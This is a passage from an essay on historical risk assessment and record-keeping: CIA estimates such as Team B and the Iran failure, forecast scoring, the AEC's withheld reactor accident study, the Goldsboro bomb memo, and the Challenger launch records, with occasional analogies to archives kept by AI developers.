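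Of the three outside teams, two examined technical questions and the third, which people usually mean by "Team B", examined Soviet objectives. In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the third team argued that the agencies had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It believed Moscow was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

Details leaked to the press almost at once. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) criticised how the exercise was run. The committee thought the technical teams had been useful, but that the choice of members for the third team had predetermined its conclusions. The agencies had also sent fairly junior analysts to debate eminent outsiders. The committee did not try to judge whose forecasts were correct, which nobody could have done reliably in 1978. Opinion inside the CIA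 was also unsettled. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft memo, asked whether to revere the report, discard it or treat it as "a useful but unsteady step".

The CIA released Team B's report in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and outsiders could then compare it with events. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the team's description of the Soviet economy as large and expanding. The team also expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. Garthoff, whom the article also quotes, concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms "proved to be wrong".

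The report still has defenders. According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), Team B taught the CIA to avoid mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an adversary reasons as you do. The institute was praising Team B's criticism of the agencies' methods, while Garthoff was judging its claims about Soviet forces and aims. Mirror-imaging was a real problem, as the Cuba estimate had shown, but identifying it did not give Team B evidence for its own, more alarming view.

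### Iran

The CIA also asked Robert Jervis, a political scientist consulting for the agency, to study why its analysts had failed to foresee the fall of the Shah, Iran's pro-American ruler, in early 1979. He wrote most of the 186-page study that spring, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records. After the CIA declassified the study, he published it in 2010 with his reflections and CIA officials' replies.

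To avoid hindsight, Jervis examined only the information that CIA analysts had between the summer of 1977 and November 1978, and asked what they concluded from it and what they could have concluded. He did not ask whether the agency should have gathered better information. His method works only if an organisation keeps the reports its analysts read as well as the ones they wrote.

In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis explains how expectations can survive contrary evidence. Analysts believed that the Shah would use force if the unrest became truly dangerous. When he held back, they concluded that he was still in control, so it would have been hard for anything short of his fall to prove them wrong.

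*Iran: Continuity Through 1985*, a draft estimate from 23 August 1978, avoided serious discussion of any alternative to the Shah, according to a CIA memo. The agencies planned to consider the draft on 12 September but never did. The CIA formally abandoned it on 1 February 1979, the day Ayatollah Khomeini returned from exile to lead the revolution. A collection of finished estimates would not include this draft, though it is among the clearest evidence of what the agencies believed that summer.

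*Policy Perception and Misperception*, an article on the Iranian crisis, points out that many of the American officials involved blamed the CIA in their memoirs. Jervis's study gives historians a source other than those memoirs. He and three colleagues returned to the case in *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution* (Connelly, Hicks and colleagues, 2021), which treated it as a textbook example of failed prediction.

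### What "a serious possibility" means

A forecast can be hard to judge even when the full text survives. In March 1951 the agencies wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had taken the phrase to mean about a 65 per cent chance. The other members of the Board of National Estimates had approved the same sentence, but when he asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, according to an account quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018).

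Kent wanted estimators to agree on what each word meant in numbers. A similar problem arose in 1961, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Castro. Their staff put the chance of success at about 30 per cent, but the chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this as encouragement, and the landing failed.

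Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey for the CIA's journal in which people broadly agreed on the meaning of "probable" and its near equivalents but disagreed widely about many other expressions. Someone who opened an archive of AI risk assessments in twenty years would have the same trouble interpreting a phrase such as "cannot rule out" unless it came with a number.

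### How to score a forecast

Abbot Smith (1969), in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, described how he once tried to calculate what share of the CIA's judgements had been correct, then gave up. There were at least 25,000 judgements to check, and most were so easy that a high score would mean little. Many were impossible to check because they depended on things that never happened, such as how another country would respond to an American policy that the government then dropped. A warning might also lead officials to prevent the event, which would make an accurate warning look like a mistake.

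Later researchers got further by using forecasts with numbers attached. Suppose three analysts each make 100 forecasts, and half of the events happen.

| Analyst | Forecasts | What happened | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all 100 events | 50 happened | 0.25 |
| B | 90% for 50 events, 10% for the other 50 | 45 of the first group and 5 of the other happened | 0.09 |
| C | 80% for 50 events, 20% for the other 50 | 45 of the first group and 5 of the other happened | 0.10 |

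Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Analysts A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't, a quality statisticians call discrimination. Without it, A's forecasts are useless. Analyst C discriminates as well as B but is underconfident, because events C called 80 per cent likely happened 90 per cent of the time.

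The last column shows the Brier score, which measures both qualities together. It is the average of the squared gaps between each forecast's probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Anyone who noticed C's habit could change every 80 to 90 and every 20 to 10, which would bring C's score down to B's.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, applied methods of this kind to 1,514 forecasts made by Canadian government analysts over about six years. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises Canada's leaders, according to Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. Each forecast had a numerical probability. In examples Mandel gave in the magazine Policy Options, "very unlikely" meant one chance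 in ten and "almost certain" meant nine in ten. Mandel and Barnes compared these probabilities with what happened.

Calibration and discrimination were very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. Most of the remaining error came from underconfidence, as with analyst C. The underconfidence was worse on harder questions, and adjusting the stated probabilities afterwards reduced it.

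These results don't show that American estimates of Soviet missiles were better than they looked. The Canadian analysts mostly forecast political events over shorter periods, and a long run of ordinary successes can hide one disastrous failure. Barnes had worked for the secretariat himself, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the scoring because the published examples leave out sensitive details. Still, the study answers part of Smith's objection. With enough forecasts, clear wording and recorded outcomes, researchers can judge how far to trust a group's probabilities.

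A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts. The researchers could score only the 2,013 that used probability terms that convert to numbers. Those were again well calibrated but underconfident. The researchers also found no support for Smith's worry about easy questions, since the analysts did as well on their reports' key judgements as on the rest. But about 44 per cent of the forecasts could not be scored, even though all of them had been kept. AI developers' archives could lose as much of their value if the forecasts in them are worded the same way, even if the developers also keep the test data behind each one.

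### What the released estimates leave out

Censors removed the evidence behind some of the most important judgements. The September 1961 estimate begins with the statement that new information had sharply reduced the figure for Soviet ICBMs. The version the State Department published has long gaps in the passage on intelligence coverage, including one of seven lines. Garthoff identifies satellite photographs as the main source, but readers with only the redacted text cannot judge whether the new evidence justified the new figure. The CIA later released 189 more documents on the missile gap, along with fuller versions of some it had already published, according to its *What was the Missile Gap?*.

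Early drafts are harder to find than final texts. In November 1962 a CIA official circulated a new draft of the agency's internal review of its work on Cuba and asked recipients to return the earlier one. The CIA kept this memo secret until 2023 (CIA, 1962). Drafts could show which judgements changed during the meetings and who wanted the change. For most estimates, readers see only the agreed wording and any disagreement recorded in the footnotes.

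The released texts also cannot show whether anyone in power read them. Officials were most likely to read the summary, which was at first 11 or 12 pages long. By the late 1970s, a full estimate on Soviet nuclear forces often filled 200 or 300 pages in three volumes. Abbot Smith thought that senior officials judged all the estimates by the two or three that mattered to them, and remembered the failures.

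Even when officials used an estimate, they could take one part and ignore another. In 1950 NSC 68, the policy paper that set out early American strategy in the Cold War, used a CIA forecast that the Soviets would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. It left out the CIA's view that having 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. Garthoff could see this because he had both the policy paper and the estimate.

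## The reactor accident study that was withheld until 1973

The CIA released its estimates of Soviet forces after the Soviet Union had collapsed, but the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) withheld a study of reactor accidents while power companies were ordering ever larger reactors. It released the study only when a lawyer threatened to sue. Congress had made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, later gave its staff historian full access to the files. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), the historian's book, uses the minutes, drafts and letters to reconstruct the decision to withhold the study.

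### The 1957 study

In the 1950s, companies would not build reactors without insurance against a catastrophe. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover, and Congress planned to add $500 million from the government. Before it did, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), asked how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. The AEC passed the question to scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They answered it in the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), which engineers usually call WASH-740.

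In the worst of their three cases, a large amount of radioactivity escaped under very unfavourable conditions. The scientists estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage outside the plant. They could only guess at the probability, which they put between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per year for each reactor. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, the insurance law, with little debate, although the worst case would have cost more than twelve times the total cover.

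### Bigger reactors, worse figures

The update began when Chet Holifield, a senior member of the Joint Committee, casually asked at a 1964 hearing whether the AEC would revise the study before requesting an extension of the act, which was due to expire in 1967. Commissioner James Ramey said it would. Brookhaven agreed to do the work, and Clifford Beck, a senior AEC regulator, chaired a steering committee of officials. On 5 August the committee agreed that the report should be neither so pessimistic that it turned the public against nuclear energy nor so optimistic that it looked like a "white-wash". Some members expected better results than in 1957 because engineers had since added safety systems.

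Brookhaven modelled a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, at least five times as much as the one in the 1957 study, and containing more radioactive material. Safety systems might have offset the added danger, but Kenneth Downes, who led the team, saw his task as modelling the worst accident that nobody could prove impossible. He assumed that the core melted, the emergency systems failed and a large hole opened in the containment building around the reactor. When AEC staff pointed to recent safety improvements, he replied that these were unproven, insignificant or liable to fail.

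| | 1957 study | 1964–65 update |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical output of the reactor | 100 to 200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 |
| Injuries | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Probability per reactor per year | A guess, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | None from Brookhaven |

The injury figure for the update comes from the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. Brookhaven's team soon removed the estimates of deaths and injuries from its draft because it thought the numbers were too uncertain and too likely to cause an emotional reaction.

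The team also refused to estimate the probability of the accident because it lacked data, so readers could not tell whether 45,000 deaths was a serious prospect or an extremely remote one. The AEC therefore hired the Planning Research Corporation, which examined about 1,500 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). The company was 95 per cent confident that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor-year.

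That figure matches a simple calculation. If the true rate were one in 500, the chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be (499/500)^1500, or about 5 per cent. Such a record therefore makes any higher rate unlikely, but it cannot prove that the rate is much lower. To show in the same way that the rate was below one in a million, the AEC would have needed about three million reactor-years without a catastrophe.

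Another NRC historian, Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes a separate attempt that combined expert judgement with data on component failures and produced probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. AEC staff concluded that all these estimates were useless. An annual probability of one in 500 would mean two major accidents a year among a thousand reactors, while one in 100 million would mean about one accident in 100 million years of running a single reactor.

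### Why the Commission kept quiet

The AEC needed a frightening worst case to persuade Congress that the industry still required government insurance. If Brookhaven had assumed that the containment building would hold, little radioactivity would have escaped and the Price-Anderson Act would have looked unnecessary. But frightening figures would also help coal producers campaigning against nuclear subsidies and residents fighting proposed plants.

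The internal papers show officials weighing this openly. Stanley Szawlewicz, whose division promoted civilian reactors, warned that opponents would ignore any statement that the accident was improbable. David Okrent, who represented the AEC's safety advisers on the steering committee, complained that his colleagues seemed to hope another group would "supply optimistic probabilities".

On 16 December 1964 Beck proposed two public reports. A short one would say, without giving numbers, that the consequences were worse than estimated in 1957, and a technical volume would follow months later. In January he showed drafts to the safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association. Its chairman, Harold Vann, suggested sending Congress only a brief statement while other experts reviewed the drafts. The AEC's five commissioners did not hear about the problem until 17 March 1965.

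One of them, John Palfrey, objected a week later. The AEC was considering reactors in cities while arguing that manufacturers still needed protection from the cost of an accident. Palfrey told his colleagues that this amounted to calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations, but not small enough" for the industry to bear. He wanted to publish the study because he thought withholding it would make the AEC look worse, but he eventually went along with the decision to withhold it.

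On 18 June the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter saying that a major accident was very unlikely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study. Holifield had already approved a draft of it. Congress soon extended the act for ten years.

Officials then misled people who asked about the study. Ramey persuaded the editors of the trade journal *Nucleonics* not to write about it. When David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against a plant at Bodega Bay in California, asked Palfrey for a copy, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". This was defensible only in that the report was unfinished, since drafts on both the probability and the consequences of an accident existed. In October 1965 Pesonen accused the AEC in *The Nation* of abandoning or suppressing the study.

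There is a reasonable case for the AEC's silence. Walker, who criticises the decision, accepts that it did not deprive engineers of vital information. They already knew that a larger reactor would do more harm if every safety system failed, and Seaborg's letter summarised that conclusion accurately. Publishing a death toll without a probability could also mislead people. At an American Nuclear Society meeting in February 1965, many delegates opposed publication, saying that people quoted the 1957 study out of context more often than in context. An AI developer could make the same argument against releasing a test of what its model can do with every safeguard removed.

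This argument supports explaining the figures carefully, or perhaps waiting for a better estimate of the probability, but not denying that the study existed or showing drafts to the industry while withholding them from the public. The AEC may also have overestimated the danger of publishing. According to Walker, opponents of the early plants had rarely mentioned the 1957 figures, although anyone could read them. He considers the suppression "probably inevitable" but inept, because too many people already knew about the update.

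### How the update came out

Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966, a year after the AEC withheld the study. The AEC still refused requests for it from antinuclear groups. It also refused Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, but promised him a new study. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue, and the AEC's leaders decided they had to release the original study. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an antinuclear newsletter, credits the release to a freedom-of-information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which may have been part of the same effort.

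The release included the estimate of 45,000 deaths, which Brookhaven's team had dropped as too uncertain. The AEC now had to explain the figure and why it had withheld the study for eight years. It sent Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was already leading its new study, to tell Congress that the old worst-case calculations were "far from reality".

It is hard to tell how much trust the AEC lost because of the update, since it was already distrusted for other reasons. In 1971 a federal court had sharply criticised it for neglecting environmental hazards, and in 1972 critics accused it of silencing a staff witness who disagreed with its position on emergency cooling. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish it. But the update did particular damage because the AEC's own papers proved that Pesonen had been right. The AEC could have avoided this embarrassment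 by destroying the drafts in 1965, and historians would have had little beyond Seaborg's letter. A rule that requires release but not preservation would reward destroying records.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC had recruited Rasmussen in 1972 to estimate the probability and consequences of an accident. Its general manager hoped the new study would "bury" WASH-740. Ramey did not want Rasmussen to examine consequences until he had convincing probabilities, and said in January 1973, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Ramey agreed in May 1973, after Rasmussen gave a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. Rasmussen's team had done little of the detailed analysis by then.

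The team's main tool was the fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose cooling fails only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if a fire or manufacturing defect also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, cooling will fail about eleven times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and an analyst who overlooks one can mistake a dangerous system for a very safe one.

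The August 1974 draft put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, almost 60 times the one-in-a-million figure experts had long repeated. The main causes were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than the large pipe breaks and vessel failures that had worried regulators. Rasmussen's team expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant.

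In November 1974 the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club told the AEC that the risk was more than 400 times higher than the draft of WASH-1400 suggested (Gruss, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*). The final report came out in 1975. Its executive summary, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, stated that other hazards were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. This compared well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with highly uncertain estimates for nuclear plants. A footnote explained that the comparison covered only deaths soon after an accident, so it left out cancers that would appear years later.

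In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the general method but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities. The group could not tell whether they were too high or too low. It also thought that the executive summary represented the full report poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and rejected parts of the study. A Science News headline, *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979), made this sound like a rejection of the whole study.

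Two months later, a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers, and Wellock argues that the accident helped restore the study's reputation. The NRC later made the method part of its regulation. Because the NRC had published the analysis, critics could find its mistakes and other engineers could improve on it. Brookhaven's assumptions and the one-in-500 estimate received no public scrutiny for eight years.

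### The Goldsboro memo

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. Neither produced a nuclear explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote a secret memo about a popular account of the accident. He corrected several errors but agreed that the danger had been real. He wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe (Connecticut Public, 2013).

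Jones argued that a B-52 breaking up in flight was likely to release its bombs almost as it would in an attack. He concluded that the Mark 39 bomb was not safe enough for planes on airborne alert, according to The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013). The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained Jones's memo through a freedom-of-information request, and the Guardian published it in September 2013. US law allows weapon design data to be kept secret indefinitely, but the Mark 39 had left service in 1966, three years before Jones wrote the memo.

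*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), a historian's account of the accident, quotes a 1987 Sandia review of what happened inside one bomb. As the plane twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that the crew would normally have removed. The bomb's generator supplied power, the parachute opened, a timer ran, and a switch sent the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground. Another switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe" and prevented a nuclear explosion.

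Months before the memo came out, *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation* (Maggelet, 2013) disputed the claim that the bomb was one step from exploding. Two crew members had to apply aircraft power, at a specific voltage and for a specific time, before the cockpit-controlled switch could turn to "arm". An unnamed weapons expert told Breaking Defense (2013) that the story was "hype". *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* adds that the bomb's firing unit never charged. These points do not contradict Jones, because the switch was there to block those last steps. Even in Sandia's internal film about the accident, a speaker acknowledged that some people could say the bomb had worked exactly as designed.

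The disagreement is about how easily the crash could have turned the switch. According to the film, similar switches had operated by accident in about 30 other incidents. Mark Gubrud, commenting on Wellerstein's article, replied that 30 cases across all the hours such switches had spent in service implied a low chance in any one crash, though he worried about a short circuit. Sandia's February 1961 analysis of the other bomb, which appears in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), showed that the impact had turned its switch indicator to "armed" but had also damaged the contacts needed for detonation.

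The archive's editor first thought this damaged bomb had come closest to exploding, but corrected the mistake two days later with Schlosser's help. Old technical records are easy to misread without advice from someone who knows the system.

Before the release, the US government repeatedly denied that safety flaws in its weapons had endangered American civilians, according to The Independent's *Revealed*. But in 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara privately told officials that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". Much of the technical detail was already in print by 2013, so the memo attracted attention mainly because a government safety engineer had written it.

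Secrecy may also have slowed repairs by shielding officials from public pressure. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers found four other weapon types that needed urgent attention. In 1979 the Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle, but the 1987 review still listed the same four as a concern.

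## The Challenger launch records

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The AEC had kept its reactor study closed for eight years, but NASA had to hand over its papers on Challenger almost at once. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the accident. The Rogers Commission published its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* that June. Ten years later, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the same papers to argue that the Commission had misunderstood how the accident happened.

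### Flight Readiness Review

Before each flight, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings at which engineers and managers certified that every part of the shuttle was ready. Contractors certified their own parts in writing (Level IV). Project managers at NASA's space centres reviewed those certificates (Level III) and passed them to the shuttle programme's manager in Houston (Level II). About two weeks before launch, NASA's associate administrator for space flight chaired the final review (Level I).

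Engineers brought charts of test results, damage on earlier flights and their reasons for thinking the next flight safe. Participants signed the documents at every level of review. The material was condensed as it moved up, much as an AI developer condenses its scores and risk assessments into a system card. According to *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), thick packages of charts were cut to two pages, and day-long arguments to ten minutes, by the time they reached the top. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing that linked cold weather to seal damage was reduced to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

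### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The company Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a main ring and a backup, sealed each joint between segments, and nobody expected hot gas to reach either one.

In 1977 a test showed that pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing, which could leave the backup ring loose. Marshall accepted this finding in December 1982 and reclassified the joint as one that had no reliable backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. NASA then waived its rule requiring a backup. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed the backup ring would work in all but the worst cases.

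| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why NASA kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | Nobody raised it at the next Level I review |
| February 1984 | Damage in a segment joint and a nozzle joint | Engineers calculated a worst case of 0.090 inches, and a test ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed |
| January 1985, at 53°F | Gas had passed the main ring in two segment joints, and heat had reached a backup ring | The exposure was short and there was a backup |
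| April 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and its backup had lost 0.032 | Engineers blamed a weak leak check and increased its pressure |

Successive tests gave NASA different safety margins. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, told the Commission that an O-ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, about two and a half times the worst damage seen in a segment joint. But when NASA first accepted the damage, its reviewers compared a predicted maximum loss of 0.090 inches with tests in which a ring had lost 0.095 inches and still sealed, a margin of about 5 per cent. The damage to a nozzle joint's O-ring in April 1985 was almost twice the predicted maximum.

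Thiokol also tested how quickly a compressed ring springs back to fill a widening gap. At 100°F the ring never lost contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. A booster joint had to seal within about 0.6 seconds of ignition, so the 75°F result was a reason to doubt the backup ring even on a warm day.

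In July 1985 Marshall placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters because of the nozzle damage. Mulloy waived it for each of the next six flights. On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president of a possible "catastrophe of the highest order" and asked for a dedicated team to fix the joint. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the team's progress with the word "HELP!" On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy and a colleague later called that entry an error.

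### The teleconference of 27 January

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch, far colder than on any earlier flight. At 8:45 the evening before, Thiokol's engineers in Utah joined a telephone conference with NASA staff in Alabama and at the launch site in Florida. Boisjoly said that sealing the joint with a cold ring would be like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Someone pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the damage at 53°F had been much worse, but he could not quantify the danger.

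Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any previous flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight.

At about 10:30 Thiokol's staff left the call for a planned five-minute break that lasted thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then returned to the call and recommended launching. Lund later testified that his team had ended up trying to prove the booster would fail, when normally they had to prove it would work.

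Mulloy called the programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, later that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. He did not mention Thiokol's objections.

### The Commission's account

The Rogers Commission judged the decision to launch "flawed" because the people who made it did not know about the recent O-ring damage, Thiokol's initial recommendation against launching below 53°F, or its engineers' continued opposition. Aldrich, the associate administrator and two senior officials at the launch site all testified that nobody had told them. Mulloy said he had not told them because Thiokol and Marshall had resolved the matter at their own level. The Commission thought Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to please a major customer.

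The Rogers Commission found that NASA and Thiokol had never properly analysed their own temperature data. On 27 January managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. When the Commission looked at all 24 flights, it found damage to segment joints on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is (7×6×5×4)/(24×23×22×21), or about one in 300. That calculation leaves out another cause of damage. NASA had begun testing these joints for leaks at a higher pressure before any of the four cold flights, and the higher pressure could blow holes in the protective putty. Six of the 15 flights after that change had damage, and the same calculation for those flights gives about one in 91. Readers can check this because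 the Commission printed the result of every flight, including those without damage.

The Commission's own findings complicate its claim that warnings did not reach NASA's top officials. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the history of O-ring damage, and the Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But Marshall and Thiokol had also advised headquarters that it was safe to keep flying.

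### Vaughan's study

The Commission had about three months for its work, and it worked from briefings by its investigators and from keyword searches. But it numbered every page of its evidence and indexed the evidence by date, name and subject. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the public can consult 148 boxes of papers submitted to the Commission, as well as transcripts and recordings.

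Vaughan expected to find managers breaking rules to stay on schedule. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 per cent of those interviewed had never testified in public. She used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the engineers' risk assessments for every shuttle launch. She also conducted her own interviews, returning to the same people so often that she could not count the interviews. She waited until 1992 to question the five most important NASA managers, so that she knew the files well enough to ask something new.

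After a year, Vaughan examined three of the most controversial apparent violations and concluded that the officials had followed NASA's rules. She abandoned her theory and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 onwards. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that engineers repeatedly found unexpected damage, treated it as a warning, analysed it and decided that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight succeeded, that decision became the precedent for accepting slightly more risk. She called this the normalization of deviance, in which people inside an organisation come to see as normal what outsiders would find alarming.

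Most of the engineers who opposed the launch had helped write the earlier assessments. In Vaughan's view, tight budgets and a crowded schedule seemed ordinary to both engineers and managers, and the review system removed doubts as it condensed the evidence. She therefore thought that replacing the managers would not prevent another accident.

### Where the two readings part

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. She traced them to a 1981 procedure that required engineers to judge whether any danger remaining after all precautions was acceptable. The Commission had missed this because it requested only the booster charts. She was right about the phrase, but Feynman's main complaint was that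 NASA treated each safe return as evidence that it could lower its standards. Her account of precedents describes a similar pattern, but with more engineering analysis between flights.

The dispute over the waivers is harder to settle. Commission members took "waive" to mean "ignore", but Vaughan showed that a waiver at NASA was a formal exception that followed an extra review. However, Marshall's 1980 definition of a launch constraint required a good reason to believe that the problem would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy argued that the stronger leak check was such a reason, yet nozzle rings eroded on four of the six flights for which he waived the constraint. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, and the Commission found no mention of this constraint in any review briefing. These documents count against Vaughan's claim that nobody broke a rule.

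They also disagree about a 1977 report by Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer. Vaughan accused the Commission of reporting that Ray had called the joint's design "unacceptable", when he had written that making "no change" to it was unacceptable and had listed possible improvements. The Commission's chapter on the joint's history quotes Ray correctly, but its introduction says more loosely that engineers had judged the design unacceptable. The Commission also found that Ray had written a much stronger memo in 1979, signed by his superior, which called Thiokol's confidence in the joint "completely unacceptable".

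Boisjoly explained in his memo that by "catastrophe" he meant "loss of human life," and he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. Vaughan's reading of the word as bureaucratic language, based on NASA's use of it as an official category for more than 700 shuttle parts, is her least convincing. The memo does support her wider argument, since Boisjoly described flying without fear of failure as the "mistakenly accepted position" up to then. On the night before the launch, he still told NASA why he had been comfortable flying in normal weather.

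The Commission's choice of witnesses also shaped its account. Vaughan counted 15 working engineers on the teleconference, and the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the Utah room had spoken in favour of the launch, but he acknowledged that some later said they supported the decision. The interview transcripts preserved the views of people who had stayed silent.

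Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed. By her account, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had tried to stop the launch, and her explanation implied that people could hardly have acted differently. The managers' agreement is weaker support for her interpretation than it may seem, because her book cleared them of misconduct.

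### What nobody wrote down

The record is thinnest for the half hour when Thiokol changed its mind. Every site had muted its line, so investigators had to reconstruct the discussion from participants' memories. Lund testified that Marshall had rejected his reasoning and that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. Mason said these remarks had little effect on him. Mulloy admitted asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, but he could not remember whether he had asked this during the break and doubted that anyone in Utah had heard him.

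Neither NASA nor Thiokol ever brought all the participants together to compare accounts. Some learned what had happened at the other sites the night before the launch only when they read the eighth chapter of Vaughan's draft.

Even open discussion left gaps in the record. The morning after the teleconference, Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, warned NASA about ice on the launch pad. Rockwell's vice president recalled saying that the company could not assure a safe flight, but Aldrich remembered him describing a small additional risk and not asking for a delay. Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the joint, but told the Commission he had not said so "to the right people". Vaughan found that engineers often expressed serious worries through euphemisms such as "a bad day", which an outsider could easily overlook in a transcript.

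The National Archives collection is also incomplete. The personal and engineering papers of Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's manager at the launch site, are in a separate archive, according to the Online Archive of California's *Finding Aid for the Mark Maier NASA Challenger disaster collection*.

### Columbia

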